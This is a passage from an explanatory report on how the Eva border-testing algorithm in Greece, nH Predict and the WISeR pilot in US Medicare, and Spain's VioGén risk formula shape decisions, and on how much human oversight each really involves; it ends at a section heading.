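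Eva's designers evaluated it themselves, and five of the paper's nine authors sat on the government's COVID-19 taskforce. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the American care programme, praised the system in a *Nature* commentary that Low (2021) reposted, but he relied on the designers' figures. The designers also compared Eva with fairly weak alternatives. Nobody compared it with epidemiologists allocating tests from the same recent results. The study therefore shows that using fresh data from travellers worked better than using published statistics or testing at random, but not that the algorithm worked better than expert judgement.

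Finding more infections does not settle whether Greece should have opened its borders. Eva caught about 40% of infected travellers without symptoms, according to Exemplars in Global Health's *Machine learning tool slowed the spread of COVID in Greece*, so more than half of them got through. In December 2020, two opposition members of parliament questioned the deputy minister for civil protection about the algorithm, and his reply also addressed whether tourism had affected the course of the pandemic (Greek General Secretariat for Civil Protection, 2020).

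### What the form left out

The General Data Protection Regulation requires data minimisation, which means collecting no more personal data than a task needs. Before launch, the designers worked with lawyers, epidemiologists and officials to decide what the form could ask. They left out occupation, medical history and risky behaviour, although all three might have helped predict infection. Eva therefore gave two otherwise similar travellers the same estimate even if one had spent the previous week in nightclubs and the other had been cautious.

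The designers accepted that this made Eva less accurate. Nobody knows by how much, because finding out would have required the missing data. Age and sex turned out to be useless for selecting travellers, so the form could have left them out.

The government kept names and contact details for contact tracing and passed only pseudonymised or aggregated data to the algorithm. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health* why removing names was not enough. If only one woman in her thirties arrives from the Maltese island of Gozo on a certain day and she tests positive, anyone with the airline's passenger list can work out who she is. A common protection is to make every group in the data large enough to hide its members, but Eva's designers could not control how many people came from Gozo.

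### What people still decided

Eva took over the choice of whom to test. Border agents could still choose travellers to test themselves, but did so for only 0.6% of arrivals. The study left these travellers out of its comparisons, so it cannot show whether the agents chose well. The agents probably had little useful information that Eva lacked, because they could notice symptoms such as a cough, but Eva was meant to find infected people who seemed well.

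Officials kept the decisions with larger consequences. The Secretary General of Public Health set the number of tests for each of the 40 points of entry. Officials also had to weigh the cost of transporting samples against the infections that a better network of laboratories would catch. They were reluctant to put a price on an infection, so the designers built a tool that showed them the results of different choices and let them pick.

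People also decided which countries went on the grey list. An estimated infection rate above 0.5% usually started a discussion, but the taskforce and the prime minister's office made the decision and refused to commit to a fixed cut-off. Grey-listing a country reduced arrivals from it by about 39%, partly because tests were expensive and hard to get, so caution made sense. Ten countries went on the list. The designers estimate that acting on Eva's figures, rather than nine days later on published case counts, kept out additional infected travellers equal to 6.7% of the number Eva caught at the border.

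Because officials used the estimates in this way, the designers rejected a more complex machine learning model, whose estimates could change in ways that no epidemiologist could have explained to a foreign government. When the designers added a single positive test from one country to the model's data, its estimate for a second country fell by 81% and its estimate for another rose by 504%.

### What a wrong selection cost

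A selected traveller gave a sample and isolated for a day or two until the result came back. If it was negative, they could continue their holiday. At a rate of two infections per 1,000 tests, Eva's roughly 5,400 daily tests would have found about 11, so more than 99% of the people it selected were not infected. That was acceptable because uninfected travellers only had to isolate briefly, while a missed infection could spread.

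A laboratory also checked each prediction before a traveller faced anything more serious than a test. Travellers went into quarantine because they had tested positive, whatever Eva had estimated. A liver patient whom the Transplant Benefit Score wrongly ranks low gets no such check. The test was still compulsory for those selected, at least under the 2021 rules published by the travel news site GTP (2021), which allowed the authorities to refuse entry to anyone who declined it.

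The burden of testing fell unevenly. Almost all travellers from a high-risk country might have to take a test, however careful they had been, because of the results of others from the same place. The estimate for a country with few travellers also depended heavily on results from elsewhere. When Scheimer asked about discrimination, Bastani replied that people hold prejudices about who is risky and that an algorithm tied to actual outcomes could reduce them.

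That defence is stronger for Eva than for many other systems. Eva's target was a laboratory result, not a proxy such as medical cost, and testing more people from one country did not in itself raise that country's estimated rate. Exploration also helped, because Eva kept testing travellers from countries with bad records and could detect when those countries improved. The defence would be much weaker if a government used the same method to decide whom to search or turn away.

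### When tests were no longer scarce

Eva's advantage over random testing shrank when Greece could test a larger share of arrivals, as in October 2020, when fewer tourists came and it could test about 31% of them. A country that can test everyone does not need such a system, and one without a central database of results could not run it properly.

The original deployment ended around 30 October, when the season closed and Greece returned to lockdown, but the government used Eva again in 2021. From 14 May that year, arriving travellers needed a recent negative test, according to the Council of Europe's *Sanitary Rules* (2021). The visitor site Thessaloniki Travel lists a vaccination certificate as an alternative and adds that a system based on Eva selected travellers for rapid tests at the border. A "health algorithm" dating from summer 2020 was still choosing travellers in March 2022, according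 to the Lefkada Slow Guide (2022). Greece abolished the passenger form on 15 March and the certificate requirement on 1 May, according to the Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Requirements for travelers to Greece* (2022). Without the form, Eva no longer had the data it needed to select travellers.

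## Whether an older patient's care is paid for: nH Predict and the WISeR pilot

In the United States, software now plays a part in deciding how many days in a nursing facility insurance will cover for an older patient. These decisions are harder to check than Eva's selection of travellers in Greece, where a laboratory test could show within two days whether a selected traveller was infected. No laboratory test can show whether an 80-year-old recovering from a broken hip needed 14 days in a nursing facility or 24.

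Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for care directly. According to the magazine Undark, roughly 55% of those eligible have instead joined Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits under contract with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets their approval first. Traditional Medicare required this for only a short list of services until January 2026, when a pilot called WISeR lengthened the list in six states.

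### What nH Predict predicts

After a stroke or a fracture, many older patients go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or rehabilitation. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, has managed this care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans since July 2019. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a new patient with records of similar past patients and estimates how long the new patient will stay. It also estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and how likely they are to return to hospital, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

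Such estimates can legitimately be used to plan a patient's discharge. If a patient will probably go home in two weeks, someone can start arranging home care and ordering safety equipment now.

Medicare pays for a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled care every day and can in practice get it only in such a facility. The estimated length of a stay, based on how long similar people stayed, is only a proxy for how long this patient will meet those conditions. Past stays also depended on what insurers would pay for and on whether anyone at home could help.

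The estimate is also a typical figure for similar patients. If the tool predicts 15 days because half of those patients stayed longer and half left sooner, an insurer that treated 15 days as a limit would cut short about half of such stays, even if the prediction was accurate for the group.

### How an estimate could become a limit

UnitedHealth says naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, all nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals. About 1,500 of them handle stays already under way. A coordinator may approve more days but may not refuse them. If the coordinator can't establish that the care is necessary, one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, decides the case on Medicare's criteria and, the company says, without relying on nH Predict.

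The company says coordinators use the estimate to help set the dates for reviewing whether a stay is still necessary, although they remain responsible for the schedule. An insurer normally stops paying for a stay after a review, so a shorter prediction can bring forward the first day coverage might end. A physician who never sees the prediction may still decide the case on a date based partly on it. Medicare requires periodic assessments, so reviews would happen without the tool, but perhaps on other days.

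Staff targets could tie decisions much more closely to the prediction. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated nH Predict and reported that managers had given staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days. In a later newsletter, Herman (2026) summarised their finding that UnitedHealth relied on the algorithm to end rehabilitation early and save money.

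For a single stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the goal applied to a coordinator's whole caseload, it would leave more room for individual cases, but not much. A coordinator with 50 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, would have a predicted total of 850 days and a margin of 8.5 days. If one patient needed nine more days than predicted, the coordinator could meet the goal only if another patient left earlier than predicted.

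Coordinators under such a target could still approve extra days, but each approval would count against them. They also choose which cases to refer to a physician and prepare those cases by collecting documents from the nursing facility. About 12 coordinators work on continuing stays for every medical director. That ratio doesn't measure how long a director spends on a case, but a director with many referrals and little time would have to rely on the coordinator's work.

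Patients could correct some of the mistakes by appealing, but few people do. The Hertel Report, citing *The New York Times*, describes how Archelle Georgiou, a former healthcare executive, tried to analyse insurers' denials. In the limited data available, people had appealed only 7% of denied claims. For a nursing stay, the patient first gets a notice that coverage is ending. UnitedHealth says in its filing that the patient receives a detailed explanation only after appealing, so somebody recovering from a stroke has to decide whether to appeal before seeing the full reasons.

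### The families' account and UnitedHealth's

In November 2023, relatives of two dead patients brought a class action in Minnesota, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. Other patients and families have since joined. Their lawyers set out the current allegations in *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, filed in January 2026.

The families allege that nH Predict's "recommendations" determined coverage in practice. They say that UnitedHealth judged coordinators on how closely they followed the tool, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from it. UnitedHealth stopped covering Gene Lokken's care after about 19 days, Glennette Kell's after about 14 and Darlene Buckner's after about eight. Frank Perry went into care four times, and each time the coverage ended after 10 to 19 days. The families say that in every case the patient's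 own clinicians had found the care necessary.

UnitedHealth replied in February that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care. The company says that coordinators have not used it for any part of prior authorisation since May 2023, and that its physicians have never relied on it to refuse a request. It also points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that CMS expects insurers to reduce unnecessary care.

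Both accounts could be partly true. A physician may have signed every denial while the coordinators who referred the cases were under pressure to match the prediction. Training materials, performance reviews and disciplinary records should provide much of the evidence on whether the coordinators faced such pressure.

The families' best statistical evidence comes from a Senate subcommittee's October 2024 report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care claims rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise began when naviHealth took over the reviews, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, and the pandemic fell in the same years. The figures are good evidence that something about the reviews changed, but they cannot show how much of the change was due to the algorithm.

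### What the 90% figure means

The families' original complaint alleged that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. Many people have since repeated the number as an error rate. For example, Techdirt's *Feds Have Warned Medicare Insurers That ‘AI’ Can’t Be Used* (2024) said the AI "consistently made major errors 90% of the time".

The share of appealed denials that are reversed can be very different from the share of all denials that are wrong. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 7% of them, and 90% of the appeals succeed. That makes 70 appeals and 63 reversals, and nobody has checked the other 930 denials. The 90% reversal rate is therefore compatible with an overall error rate anywhere from 6.3%, if all 930 were correct, to 99.3%, if none were.

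Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the share of all denials that were wrong. But some of the patients with the best cases may be too ill to appeal or have nobody to do it for them. A reversal may also rest on documents that the first reviewer did not have. The reversal rate does not measure the accuracy of nH Predict, because that would require comparing its predictions with the number of days patients needed, including all the patients whose stays the insurer approved.

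The figure is still damaging if it is right, and so is the one in the families' January motion, that over 80% of appealed prior authorisation denials were reversed. An insurer whose denials are usually reversed on appeal has good reason to examine a sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

### The rulings and the Inspector General

On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let two claims proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth states in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions. The judge held that a court could examine whether the company had followed those documents without ruling on what care Medicare owed anyone.

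The case therefore now depends on whether UnitedHealth's clinicians or the tool made the decisions, not on whether the denials were medically right. If its clinicians really made them, UnitedHealth could win even if many denials were wrong, but it could lose over medically justified denials if the families prove that the tool decided.

UnitedHealth then tried to limit the evidence by asking to begin with the narrower question of whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named patients, but the court refused. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over most of what the families wanted, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The order covers internal analyses of nH Predict, the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, and performance reviews and pay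 data for coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth must also identify the staff who took part in denying coverage to 300 potential class members.

Some of the documents go back to January 2017, more than two years before UnitedHealth's plans began using the tool. The court wanted the families to be able to compare policies and staff incentives before and after the plans adopted it. Herman gives 30 March as the deadline for producing the documents. They will not be public, so outsiders may have to wait for later rulings or a trial to learn what is in them.

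In June 2026 the Inspector General of the health department published two reports on Medicare Advantage denials. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS Health had denied a larger share of requests for skilled nursing, inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care than other insurers did, according to *Judge dismisses UnitedHealth’s defamation lawsuit against the Guardian* (2026), an article in the trade publication Becker's. Both reports highlighted naviHealth's role in such decisions.

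These findings support the families' complaint about denials more than their complaint about the algorithm. UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care. If that is true, something else explains the high denial rates there, and removing the tool might not lower them.

In July two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, pressed the three insurers for more information about denials involving AI. The Minnesota case was still pending that month, and the court had not ruled on whether nH Predict had replaced the physicians. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that owns naviHealth, maintains that physicians make the decisions.

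### WISeR brings prior approval to traditional Medicare

Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, used to drive two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection to treat back pain. On a trip in February 2026, he learned that he now needed approval first. He went back for the injection about a month later. The two round trips took ten hours of driving, Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*.

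Curry had run into WISeR, short for the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model. It began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it through 2031. By one estimate, it could affect 6.4 million people. It covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections in the spine, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Emergency care is exempt, as are services that Medicare covers only for hospital inpatients.

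CMS chose these services because it considers them vulnerable to fraud, waste and abuse, or of little value to patients. When it invited companies to apply, the agency cited an estimate that waste accounts for about a quarter of American health spending. Its argument has some merit, because traditional Medicare generally pays for each procedure, so a clinic that gives more injections earns more. An unnecessary injection may expose the patient to risk without any benefit.

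Six technology companies review the requests, one in each state. A clinic can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays it. The companies use software to evaluate requests, and CMS encourages them to use artificial intelligence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says very little is public about how these systems work or what data the companies trained them on. It sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the programme.

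A company is not allowed to refuse a request based only on the software's output. CMS says "appropriately licensed clinicians" determine every recommendation not to pay, using standard, evidence-based procedures. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports both that assurance and EFF's question about whether these clinicians have enough time and authority to override the software.

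### A fee for refusing

Medicare covers the review costs of the contractors that normally process its claims. It pays the WISeR companies a percentage of the money it saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, as Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a *Newsweek* article of November 2026. EFF puts the share at up to 20%, according to Courthouse News.

Suppose a hypothetical procedure costs Medicare $2,000 and a company receives 20% of the savings when a request is refused. The company earns nothing if it approves the request, and $400 if it refuses and the refusal stands.

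One of CMS's two safeguards against unjustified refusals is to lower payments to companies with poor quality scores, which depend on how prompt and accurate their decisions are. But the records that EFF obtained show that a low score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%. In the example, the company would still earn at least $360 for refusing and nothing for approving.

Under the second, stricter safeguard, a company loses its whole fee for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Its effect depends on how many people appeal. If patients appealed as rarely as in Georgiou's figures for private insurers, and won two-thirds of the time as they did there, the company would lose its fee on fewer than 5% of its refusals.

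The fee gives the company an incentive but does not prove that the incentive affects decisions. The clinicians who review claims may get the same salary whether they approve or refuse them. However, the company hires the clinicians, designs the software and decides how many cases each person must review in a day. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. It also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress before it took effect.

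### What happened in the first months

CMS released about 1,000 pages of records, which EFF published in September 2026. Over 800 more pages followed in October, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026) describe in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. In the pilot's first three months, two of the six companies together refused more than 20,000 requests. One of them, Virtix Health, which covers Washington state, refused more requests than it approved.

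A high refusal rate does not by itself show that the decisions were bad, because CMS picked these services believing that doctors often provide them without good reason. But if Virtix's refusals were correct, most of the requests it decided must have been unjustified or badly documented, even though the clinics knew they would be checked. In March, CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether the company was following the programme's guidance.

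That was one of four companies CMS wrote to between January and March. The table is drawn from Hanson's account of the letters.

| Company and state | Problem that CMS raised | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to clinics or patients | Blamed a late start and technical faults, which it said did not affect clinical review |
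| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters and questionable patterns of denial | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal not working by an extended deadline | None in the released records |

The companies were supposed to answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in April, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that the hospitals had once completed in about two weeks. A clinic in Ohio reported patients phoning in tears because their pain treatment had not gone ahead, and a month's delay did them some of the same harm as a refusal.

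Much of this had little to do with artificial intelligence. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. CMS did not delay the launch. Under Innovaccer's plan, neither a machine nor a person would have judged whether an Ohio patient needed the treatment, yet clinics there complained of waiting weeks for an answer.

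The letters show CMS supervising its contractors, setting deadlines and, in Innovaccer's case, threatening to withhold payment. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care or show how individual patients fared.

Researchers at the USC Schaeffer Center found limited evidence from elsewhere that prior authorisation leads to more denials and larger reductions in care when insurers use AI. More denials would be good if they prevented only useless treatment, but a denial rate cannot show whether they did.

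In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it a month earlier, but that bill stalled. The programme continues under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026.

### How much judgement a signature represents

Officially, software helps and a clinician decides in both systems. At naviHealth, a coordinator can approve care but only a physician can refuse it, and CMS also requires a clinician for refusals. This is sensible because it leaves the decisions most likely to hurt a patient to the most qualified people.

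The clinician who signs, however, is usually not the one who has treated the patient. A nurse or doctor at the bedside may know that a woman becomes confused in the evenings, or that her husband can't lift her. The reviewer learns this only if somebody writes it down. The treating clinician's judgement may also be affected by money, since the clinic or nursing facility earns money from the care. A distant reviewer with no stake in the outcome could be a useful check. But in these two systems, the reviewer works for a company that either gains when it pays for less care or earns a fee when Medicare pays for less.

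With nH Predict, the families say that targets and discipline put pressure on individual employees. In WISeR, the pressure falls on the company through its fee, and may or may not reach the person reading the file. Either arrangement could make a prediction binding in practice, even if no rule requires anyone to follow it. Some states have responded with laws that require a physician to make the decision, such as California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, but UnitedHealth and CMS both say that clinicians already make it.

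Override rates would be more informative. If the clinicians approve none of the cases that the software or a coordinator marks for refusal, either the first stage made no mistakes or the clinicians are not really checking it. The time they spend on each case would help distinguish between the two.

CMS could check how sound these decisions are by having independent clinicians re-examine a random sample, including approvals and refusals that nobody appealed. That would give the error rate, which people have wrongly taken the 90% figure to be. CMS already covers its ordinary contractors' costs, and it could likewise pay the WISeR companies for each review whatever the result, so that a reviewer could approve a doubtful case without losing the company its fee.

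## How much protection a threatened woman receives: Spain's VioGén

When a woman in Spain reports a violent partner, a formula proposes a rating of how much danger she is in, and a police officer makes the final decision. The rules are clear that the officer decides, whereas with nH Predict and WISeR people argue about whether a clinician or the software really makes the decision. Officers accept the formula's rating about 95% of the time.

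The formula is part of VioGén, the Interior Ministry's system for tracking cases of violence by men against current or former partners. It has run since July 2007 everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. By January 2025, police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the current protocol, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025).

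### From a complaint to a risk level

A case usually begins when a woman reports an assault or a threat at a police station. An officer interviews her and fills in a form, also consulting witnesses, relatives, documents and police databases where possible. According to recent press accounts, the form has 35 questions, including whether the man used a weapon, whether his violence has grown worse in the last six months and whether she has told him she wants to leave. The officer marks each item as present, absent or not known.

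The formula gives more weight to the items that studies have linked most closely to repeat violence, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create VioGén, called it a "simple algorithm" but declined to disclose it. Since March 2019, VioGén has calculated both the risk of another attack and, with the H-scale, the risk of a lethal one. A high H-scale result automatically raises the risk level, and the system can then flag the case to the judge and prosecutor as "of special relevance". The formula does not learn from new cases, and its thresholds stay fixed as the system runs.

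The officer must obtain a first result before the woman leaves the station, and then has up to 72 hours to add information. Each level commits the police to a set of measures, including those of the levels below it. The table gives the main measures. The numbers of cases are totals from the age tables in Ministerio del Interior's *Datos estadísticos* (2026).

| Level | Main police measures | Routine reassessment within | Active cases, 31 May 2026 |
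|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, calls or visits | 60 days if a court has ordered measures, otherwise 90 | 87,005 |
| Medium | Occasional checks at her home, her work and her children's school | 30 days | 14,736 |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, request for a tracking device | 7 days | 1,168 |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person, close watch on the man | 72 hours | 28 |

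At medium risk or above, the first reassessment follows the court's decision on a restraining order and normally takes place within 15 days. After a new complaint or a breach of a court order, the officer starts again with the initial form.

### Officers may raise the level but not lower it

An officer who sees signs of danger that the form does not cover may raise the risk level, but the protocol does not let officers lower it. This makes sense if a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, because a mistaken override can waste protection but cannot reduce the protection a woman receives.

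One court case suggests why the rule is useful. In September 2020 Spain's National High Court ruled against the ministry over its poor protection of a woman who had reported her husband. According to del Pozo Pérez (2023), the algorithm had rated her risk as low, and the officers recorded the level below that without further enquiries. This appears to be the case of Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband killed her in 2016. But a 2024 *New York Times* investigation, reprinted in The Star, reported that VioGén itself had given the lowest level. If del Pozo Pérez's account is right, the officers used their judgement to lower a rating that was already too low.

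The 95% figure comes from a 2014 study, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, although officials gave the *Times* the same number in 2024. The figure is weaker evidence that human oversight has become a formality than Sanz Gallardo (2026) takes it to be in *AI that suggests solutions*. Officers fill in the form using their own reading of the case, so when they agree with the result, they are partly agreeing with themselves. They also may only raise the risk level, so an officer who thinks it is too high has to accept it, and this counts as agreement.

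The outcomes of the other 5% of cases would be more informative, although the extra protection would prevent some of the attacks that could have proved an officer right.

Officers also have practical reasons to leave the risk level unchanged. A police union told the *Times* that in some places one officer looks after more than 100 victims. Raising a case from medium to high means reassessing it within a week and watching the man more often, and the same overstretched colleagues may have to do the extra work.

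### The killings and the ministry's defence

Between 2007 and the summer of 2024, current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain. Police had assessed 247 of them through VioGén, and nobody had reported the other cases. The ministry refused to give the risk levels of the 247, so the *Times* used a judicial agency's reports from 2010 to 2022, which gave the levels of 98 women whose partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of these women at negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo gives the figure as 55 out of 247, but the 55 belong to the group of 98.

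Of the 98 women killed, 55 were rated negligible or low, fewer than would be expected if the score had no connection with killings. In 2024, 83% of active cases had one of those levels, which would correspond to about 81 of the 98 women. On this rough calculation, a woman rated medium or above was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman rated lower. The real difference may be smaller, because levels can fall as a case goes on, and more than 17% of women may start at medium or above.

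The ministry's figures also show that further harm was more common at higher risk levels. About 8% of the women VioGén had rated negligible risk reported that the man had harmed them again, compared with 14% of those rated low. But 14% is a lot for a level called low risk. Officials say that repeat attacks occur in about 15% of all cases. If the two figures count the same thing, women rated low risk were in about as much danger as the average victim.

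In its defence, the ministry says that about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were killed by a partner after an assessment, and that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15%. It adds that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner.

Neither set of figures shows what officers would have done without a score. An experienced officer might have given the 55 women more protection, or less. The 0.03% doesn't show that the score works either. Nearly all women who report violence survive whatever the police do, so the share of deaths could have been tiny even if the system had assigned levels at random. The fall in repeat attacks is more impressive, but VioGén introduced standard protection measures along with the score, and those measures may have caused the fall. The rate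 would also have fallen without any better protection if women had begun to report milder violence.

Good protection can make a correct prediction look wrong. Ángeles Carmona, who heads the Spanish judiciary's observatory on domestic violence, told AlgorithmWatch about a man in Seville whom VioGén had rated as high risk and who wore a tracking wristband. The police saw the wristband's signal moving fast towards the victim's home and broke in just in time to stop him suffocating her with a pillow. If they had caught him in the street, the records would show a high score and no attack.

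Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI affects human decisions, thinks people should state their own decision before they see the machine's. If police officers did this, the ministry could compare both the officers' ratings and the formula's with what happened afterwards.

### Why killings defeat the score

López Ossorio estimates the chance that a man kills a woman after she reports him at about one in ten thousand. The ministry's total since 2007 gives a rate of three in ten thousand. Almost all warnings of an outcome this rare are false alarms.

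Suppose that men will kill 30 of 100,000 women, and that 21 of the 30 are among the 10,000 whom a risk scale rates as most in danger. That would be a very good scale, but the police would have to guard all 10,000 women to protect those 21, and the other nine would die among the 90,000 rated lower. In May 2026, by comparison, Spain was giving permanent protection to 28 women.

Antonio Pueyo, a psychology professor who has long advised the programme, argues that people should judge VioGén on new assaults, not homicides. A 2017 study by López Ossorio and his team found an AUC between 0.658 and 0.8, about as good as the American pretrial tools or somewhat better. That is respectable, though the people who ran the system also did the study. Pueyo's argument is statistically reasonable, but many women go to the police because they are afraid of being killed, and the ministry has offered a scale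 for assessing that risk since 2019.

### What the form missed about Lobna Hemid

On 11 January 2022, in a flat outside Madrid, Lobna Hemid's husband smashed a wooden shoe rack and beat her with a piece of it. She told the police that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer went through VioGén's 35 questions, the system rated Hemid's risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband spent the night in custody and was released the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed Hemid, who was 32, to death and then killed himself.

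The police report notes that Hemid was tired during the questioning and wanted to finish and go home. That affects how far anyone should trust her answers, but a yes-or-no form has no obvious place to record it. Neighbours had heard her screams and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but both told the *Times* that the police had not interviewed them. Relatives said her husband had a life-threatening cancer that made him behave erratically.

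An officer in the room saw that she was tired and still accepted the low risk level. An experienced officer might have taken her exhaustion as a reason to talk to her again the next day, or to visit her neighbours. The software did not stop the police from making that visit, but a finished form and a reassuring result may have made it seem unnecessary.

The risk level also affected what happened later. A judge granted Hemid a restraining order within days, but according to family and friends, her husband moved to a flat less than 500 metres away and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help and was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score".

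Fear can distort the answers too. A woman from a village in southern Spain, whom The Star calls Luz, got a low score after several attacks because she was afraid and ashamed to tell everything to officers, some of whom she knew. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her risk level rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection. Carmona recalled a woman so frightened that she could report only that her husband had stolen her car keys, and he killed her the next day.

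Under the current protocol, officers should interview women in private, without a time limit if possible, and find language help for those who need it. If a woman answers while her husband listens, or through a relative who interprets for her, she may say no to every question, and the formula counts those answers the same as any others. An officer can at least notice signs that she isn't speaking freely, such as repeated glances at the door.

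The form can also help an inexperienced officer. Pueyo gives the example of a young officer who meets a victim late at night and, because of the form, has to ask about jealousy, suicide threats and plans to separate. Before VioGén, Pueyo says, investigations relied on the individual officer's experience, and some officers had very little.

### The score in court

The initial assessment goes to the judge and the prosecutor with the police file, so it can also influence whether the judge orders the man to stay away. The day after González Escarraman reported that her husband had punched and choked her, a judge refused her a restraining order, citing her VioGén level and his lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later.

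In 2018 Itziar P., a psychologist in Castellón, asked a judge to stop her husband from visiting their daughters, who were two and six. She had recorded him saying that they would "all end up dead", and he had slapped the older girl. The judge refused, partly because the police had rated the risk as low. Seven months later the father killed both girls. The police rating had estimated the danger to Itziar P., although the judge had to assess the danger to her daughters. The ministry did not add a warning for children at risk until 2019.

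Judges can disagree with the score. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, who sits in Málaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that it is one element she considers. She said she sometimes grants protection orders to women rated at negligible or low risk, and sometimes sees no danger to women rated at medium or high risk. In January 2025 another judge there refused an order to a woman named Lina, whom VioGén had rated at medium risk. Three weeks later Lina died in a fire at her home, and police arrested her ex-partner. The BBC could not establish whether the rating had influenced the refusal.

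Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, says that some courts grant orders much more readily than others, and that nobody has systematically studied how VioGén affects them. Sanz Gallardo argues that the risk category anchors everyone who reads it, which is plausible but untested in these courts. Sanz Gallardo also argues that judges cannot properly question a formula they are not allowed to see, which is hard to dispute.

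A judge may also count the same facts twice, because the score comes largely from what the police have written in the file. Reading both gives the judge little more evidence than reading the file alone. Refusing a court order can then reduce the woman's protection further. Without one, a low-risk case may wait 90 days for its next assessment instead of 60, and the police may stop following it sooner.

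### What VioGén 2 changed

The ministry put a new platform, VioGén 2, into service in October 2024, and the new protocol took effect on 30 June 2025. It abolished the lowest risk level, under which the police had told some women that they saw no particular risk. The protocol concedes that men went on to attack some of these women, in certain cases seriously. "Low" now means roughly the risk an average victim would face, taking some additional risk factors into account. This definition is more honest, but a lawyer or relative who hears the word will probably still think the woman is fairly safe.

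The reform has not moved many women into the better-protected levels. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that about 85% of active cases in November 2024 were scored as carrying little risk. In May 2026, 85% were rated low risk. Most women still get advice and occasional contact.

Officers have more to do. They must check the woman's account against other sources, leave as few answers as possible at "not known", tell her what her risk level is and why, and draw up a personal safety plan with her. They must contact her at least once before they stop following a low-risk case, and some complex cases first go through an extra period of supervision. Under the protocol, the officer makes the final decision and may agree or disagree with the system, but can still disagree in one direction only. Most of the new work is collecting facts and explaining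 the result, and the risk level still depends mostly on the formula.

### Outside checks and the arguments of 2026

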